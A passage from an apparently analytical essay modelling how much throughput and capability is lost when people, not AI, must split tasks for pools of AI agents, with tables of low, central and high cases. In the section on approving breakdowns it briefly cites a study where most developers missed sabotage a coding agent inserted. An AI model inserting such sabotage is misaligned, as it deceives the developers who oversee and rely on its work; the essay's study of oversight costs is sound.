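of the time, with k running from 0 to 9, and on average seven of the nine agents are working. The pool of nine that supposedly lost nothing loses 22 per cent, unless she has a stock of leaves ready. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* also found that such variation, and the order in which the person attends to the robots, affect how many she can manage.

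*Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) added waiting times to a formula of this kind for drone operators. Predicted capacity fell by up to 67 per cent, mostly because operators lost track of the situation and needed time to catch up. It fell by 36 per cent even when the drones ran themselves and the operator handled only exceptions. The same reductions would cut nine agents to three in the first case and to 5.8 in the second.

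Useless leaves are a different matter, because they can reverse the result. Solver faults reduce throughput under either splitter and cancel out. That is convenient, since Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. Splitter faults do not cancel out. If a share u of the leaves turns out to be useful, the loss is

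1 − (u(person)/u(AI)) × (share of the pool she keeps busy).

With invented values of 90 per cent for the person and 60 per cent for the AI, the ratio is 1.5. A pool of nine agents would then produce 50 per cent more when the person does the splitting than when the AI does. For a pool of 100, the loss is still 1 − 1.5 × 0.09, or 86.5 per cent. Her better judgment makes up for her slowness only while the pool has fewer than 9 × 1.5 = 13.5 agents.

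All of this applies to certified leaves, which the person doesn't have to check. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that coding agents write 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. At the midpoints of those ranges, a person who read everything could keep up with 30/170, or less than a fifth, of the output of one agent writing continuously. If leaves have no certificate, reading therefore limits throughput so much that it hardly matters who splits the task.

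### What people manage with today's agents

Published accounts give only the total human time per piece of work, which includes reviewing, meetings and repairs as well as splitting, so they can supply only upper limits for h. The human time per piece was at most 11 minutes in the Bun rewrite, about 56 minutes in GitHub's and 2.3 hours for OpenAI's internal product. Splitting takes h/(b − 1) of human time per piece, so with b = 4 the limits are 33 minutes, 2.8 hours and 6.9 hours per split.

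The number of agents that people keep running is easier to find, and it replaces h, b and t. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation logged 3.1 agent workdays for every eight hours of human labour. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports 5.7 per researcher per day by October. If a leaf takes 30 minutes and the researchers spent all their time splitting tasks, 5.7 agents would mean h = 30 × 3/5.7, or about 16 minutes.

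Long and colleagues found similar numbers when they interviewed 14 developers at Microsoft. Most worked with two to four sessions at once, and the most each had tried was usually between three and eight. One developer, however, had sent small, isolated issues to 20 sessions in the cloud.

These people had not necessarily reached a limit. They may have had nothing else worth running, and some of their agents surely split tasks on their own. Still, people seem to have done the top-level decomposition themselves, since Help Net Security adds that researchers rarely used agents for high-level planning. In one experiment, Long and colleagues made coordination easier by giving 16 developers a tool that showed which tasks depended on each other and which agents needed attention. The developers' throughput rose by 63 per cent and they supervised one more agent at peak. The tool thus cut the time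 per task by 39 per cent (1 − 1/1.63), although the tasks were short and the figure covers monitoring as well as planning.

#### The share of work that is planning

If splitting tasks into subtasks makes up a share p of skilled work and only people may do it, handing everything else to AI can speed up the work by a factor of at most 1/p. The existing measurements of p are indirect and vary widely.

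METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked Anthropic staff about their productivity. Those using the company's best internal model put it at about 12 times what it would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If they were right, everything that people still did, including planning, took at most 1/12, or 8 per cent, of the old working time. But the estimate comes from informal Slack polls and interviews. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports what people said they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount. If output is proportional to headcount, a team of six with agents produces as much as a team of ten without them. That is a speed-up of 1.67 times, so the work people still did could take up to 60 per cent of the old working time.

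So the upper bound on p is between 8 and 60 per cent. I wouldn't rely on a range that wide, so the cases below use the number of busy agents instead.

#### How long a leaf can be

METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a given probability. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists 80 per cent horizons from 49 minutes, for a model released in November 2025, to 3.1 hours, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The same models' 50 per cent horizons were 4.9 and 17.4 hours. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that newer models finish tasks of about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months.

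Agents' time horizons are shorter on real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his adjustment for ambiguous tasks and broken tools. Part of the gap must come from the tasks themselves. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR's tests are self-contained and well specified, whereas most real work draws on earlier conversations and knowledge of the project. Somebody at METR has therefore already specified the tasks as a careful decomposer would, and the long horizons apply only to subtasks written with similar care.

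Very short leaves don't help much. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the difficulty of 228 tasks for 26 AI systems and found that it hardly changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Cutting a 30-minute leaf into fifteen two-minute ones would take about 14/3 = 4.7 further splits, or 47 minutes at h = 10, and would hardly make the pieces easier.

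It may even be best to begin with leaves that usually fail. OpenAI estimates that agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, and 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour ones. Suppose a person lets an agent try every piece whole and splits it into four only if a check rejects the result. The human time for a piece of length w is then

H(w) = (1 − p(w)) × (h + 4 × H(w/4)),

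where p(w) is the chance that the agent succeeds. Take 35 per cent for a six-hour piece, and assume 50 per cent for 1.5 hours, 80 per cent for 22.5 minutes and certain success below that. With h = 10:

- 22.5 minutes: 0.2 × 10 = 2 minutes
- 1.5 hours: 0.5 × (10 + 4 × 2) = 9 minutes
- six hours: 0.65 × (10 + 4 × 9) = 30 minutes

If she had split the six hours into sixteen leaves at the start, she would have needed five splits and then 16 × 2 minutes of repairs, or 82 minutes. Waiting for failures before splitting saves almost two-thirds of that time. It requires a check that reliably rejects bad work, and it wastes agent time, which usually costs less than hers. Running the agent again is less promising. METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third of tasks near its horizon and always failed at another third.

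Success rates also vary widely by kind of work, which an average doesn't show. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of tasks writing code for serving models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69 per cent for communication, 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for research infrastructure. A person dividing up such work would do well to split infrastructure tasks into smaller pieces than the rest.

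### Low, central and high cases for throughput

The central case uses h = 15 minutes and t = 30, which gives six busy agents, close to the 5.7 at OpenAI. Its pool of 50 agents is based on spending. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October, or about $421 for each of the 5.7 agent workdays. That price is rough because it divides a median by an average. At that price, the 90th-percentile researcher's $23,000 a day buys about 55 agent workdays. The high case has a larger pool and a slower splitter, who keeps three agents busy, as many of Microsoft's developers do. The low case has a practised splitter, long leaf tasks and few agents.

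All three use b = 4 and q = 15 minutes. They also use an assumed agent speed of four times human speed, because METR says only "several times faster".

| | Low loss | Central | High loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per split (h) | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| Agent minutes per leaf (t) | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Agents in the pool (N) | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| Leaves per problem (L) | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| Agents kept busy | 36 | 6 | 3 |
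| Loss per hour of clock time | 0% | 88% | 97% |
| Loss per hour of human time | 25% | 83% | 98% |
| Speed-up over working alone | 144 | 24 | 12 |

Even in the high case, the person gets 12 times as much done as she would without AI, which may be why the loss is easy to overlook. But these speed-ups are overstated because they leave out repairs. If 54 per cent of the two-hour leaves in the central case fail and each failure needs one more split, a leaf takes her 5 + 0.54 × 15 = 13.1 minutes instead of 5, and the speed-up drops from 24 to about 9.

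### Capability loss by kind of problem

Throughput loss can be calculated once the inputs are known. Capability loss is harder to estimate because it depends on whether a person's breakdown is better or worse than an automated one, and the few relevant comparisons come from different fields and years. Negative figures mean that more problems get solved when a person chooses the breakdown.

| Kind of problem | Low | Central | High |
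|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | −0.2 points | 1.2 points | 46 points |
| Factual questions, strong solver | −0.6 points | 0 points | 3.7 points |
| Editing scenes on request | −58 points | −1 point | 14 points |

For proofs, the low and central figures come from the 2022 comparison of human and Minerva drafts, at 100 and 200 attempts per problem. The high figure assumes a person whose first blueprints are as good as Goedel-Architect's but who has no time to revise them. She would lose the 308 Putnam problems that Goedel-Architect solved only after revisions, out of 672, or 46 percentage points. If she can revise as often as the AI does, I see no reason to expect a loss much above the central figure, but 16 rounds at Ann's two hours each would take 32 hours for one problem.

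With factual questions, the rule may force an unnecessary split. The high figure is GPT-5.1's loss with isolated subquestions, which an AI splitter could have avoided by leaving those questions whole. The low figure is the most that a strong solver gained from seeing the whole breakdown. The central figure of zero assumes that a person and an AI split such questions equally well.

The scene-editing row compares results with Gowda's breakdown to results with no breakdown. The low estimate comes from the smallest model, the central estimate from Claude Fable 5.1's overall results, and the high estimate from Claude Fable 5.1's results at choosing operations. A negative loss in this row means the breakdown helped. Stronger solvers gained less from it, so these gains may not last as models improve.

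Research judgment has no row because nobody has measured it in comparable units, but people are probably still better at it than AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports on METR's tests from November 2026, in which models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Neither task tests splitting directly, but choosing which subquestions matter in open-ended research takes much the same judgment. If people choose better, the capability loss is negative. Suppose the choice of breakdown decides the outcome of half of all such problems, and people get it right 60 per cent of the time against 40 per cent for an AI. The loss is then 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.6), or −10 percentage points. These numbers are invented, and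 there is evidence only for the negative sign.

That sign could change soon. OpenAI's researchers credited people with the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but some said their agent had helped find key ideas for training its successor. One of them, quoted in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), thought he still knew better than the agent which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

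### Splitting once, or only approving

The strict rule takes so much time mainly because the person has to split every problem. In the central case, each problem takes her five splits, or 75 minutes. If she spends 40 hours writing one procedure for 1,000 similar problems, and 10 per cent of them still need an individual breakdown, her average time per problem falls to 9.9 minutes, with 2.4 for the procedure and 7.5 for the breakdowns. Operators of robot swarms save time in the same way when they send one command to many machines, which *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes as spreading the interaction time over all of them.

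Applying the earlier proportions for writing, approving and spot-checking (120, 42 and 10 minutes) to the 75 minutes gives:

| The person's part | Minutes per problem | Agents kept busy | Loss per clock hour | Loss per human hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes every breakdown | 75 | 6 | 88% | 83% |
| Approves every breakdown | 26 | 17 | 66% | 64% |
| Writes one procedure per 1,000 problems | 9.9 | 45 | 9% | 40% |
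| Spot-checks breakdowns | 6.3 | 72 | 0% | 29% |

Approval saves only some of the person's time, because reading a breakdown still takes a third as long as writing it. It removes most of the capability loss, since the AI may propose and revise whatever works. But it probably doesn't catch much. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94 per cent missed sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. A reusable procedure saves more time, but only when there are many similar problems. With only five, the person can't keep even one agent fully busy.

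### Which inputs matter most

The next table starts from the central loss of 88 per cent per clock hour and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a leaf, in human time | 16 minutes to 40 hours | 98% to 0% |
| Agents that the work can occupy | 6 to 100 | 0% to 94% |
| Share of problems that need their own breakdown | 10% to 100% | 9% to 88% |
| Minutes per split | 5 to 60 | 64% to 97% |
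| Subquestions per split | 2 to 8 | 96% to 72% |
| Usefulness of human leaves relative to AI leaves | 0.74 to 1.5 | 91% to 82% |
| Capacity lost to inattention and waiting | 0% to 67% | 88% to 96% |
| AI minutes per split | 0 to 48 | 88% to 82% |

Leaf length comes first because it is changing fastest and the evidence on it ranges from Naam's 16 minutes to the working week in METR's latest tests. The person in the central case would need leaves 8.3 times as long to occupy all 50 agents. That is about three doublings, which would take 11 months at the rate Faisal reports. Longer leaves would remove the loss only if longer assignments took no more time to write and the pool stayed at 50. Both seem unlikely, and Naam finds that horizons in real work have grown much more slowly than the tests suggest.

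In the table of proofs, capability depends most on how many revisions the person has time for, while in scene editing it depends most on the strength of the solver. Neither figure depends on Ought.

The estimate depends little on Ought's small samples. It does not use Ought's overhead figures of 6 to 48, because people solved the leaves in those experiments. The lower end of the usefulness range does come from Ought. Mistakes by the people who built the trees contributed to the rejection of 8 out of 24 true claims, which leaves 67 per cent, and 67/90 = 0.74 if an AI managed 90 per cent. The only count of subquestions per split comes from Ought's 49 film-review trees, which averaged 3.2 subclaims each. Using 3.2 instead of 4 would reduce the number of busy agents from six to 4.4 and raise the central loss from 88 to 91 per cent.
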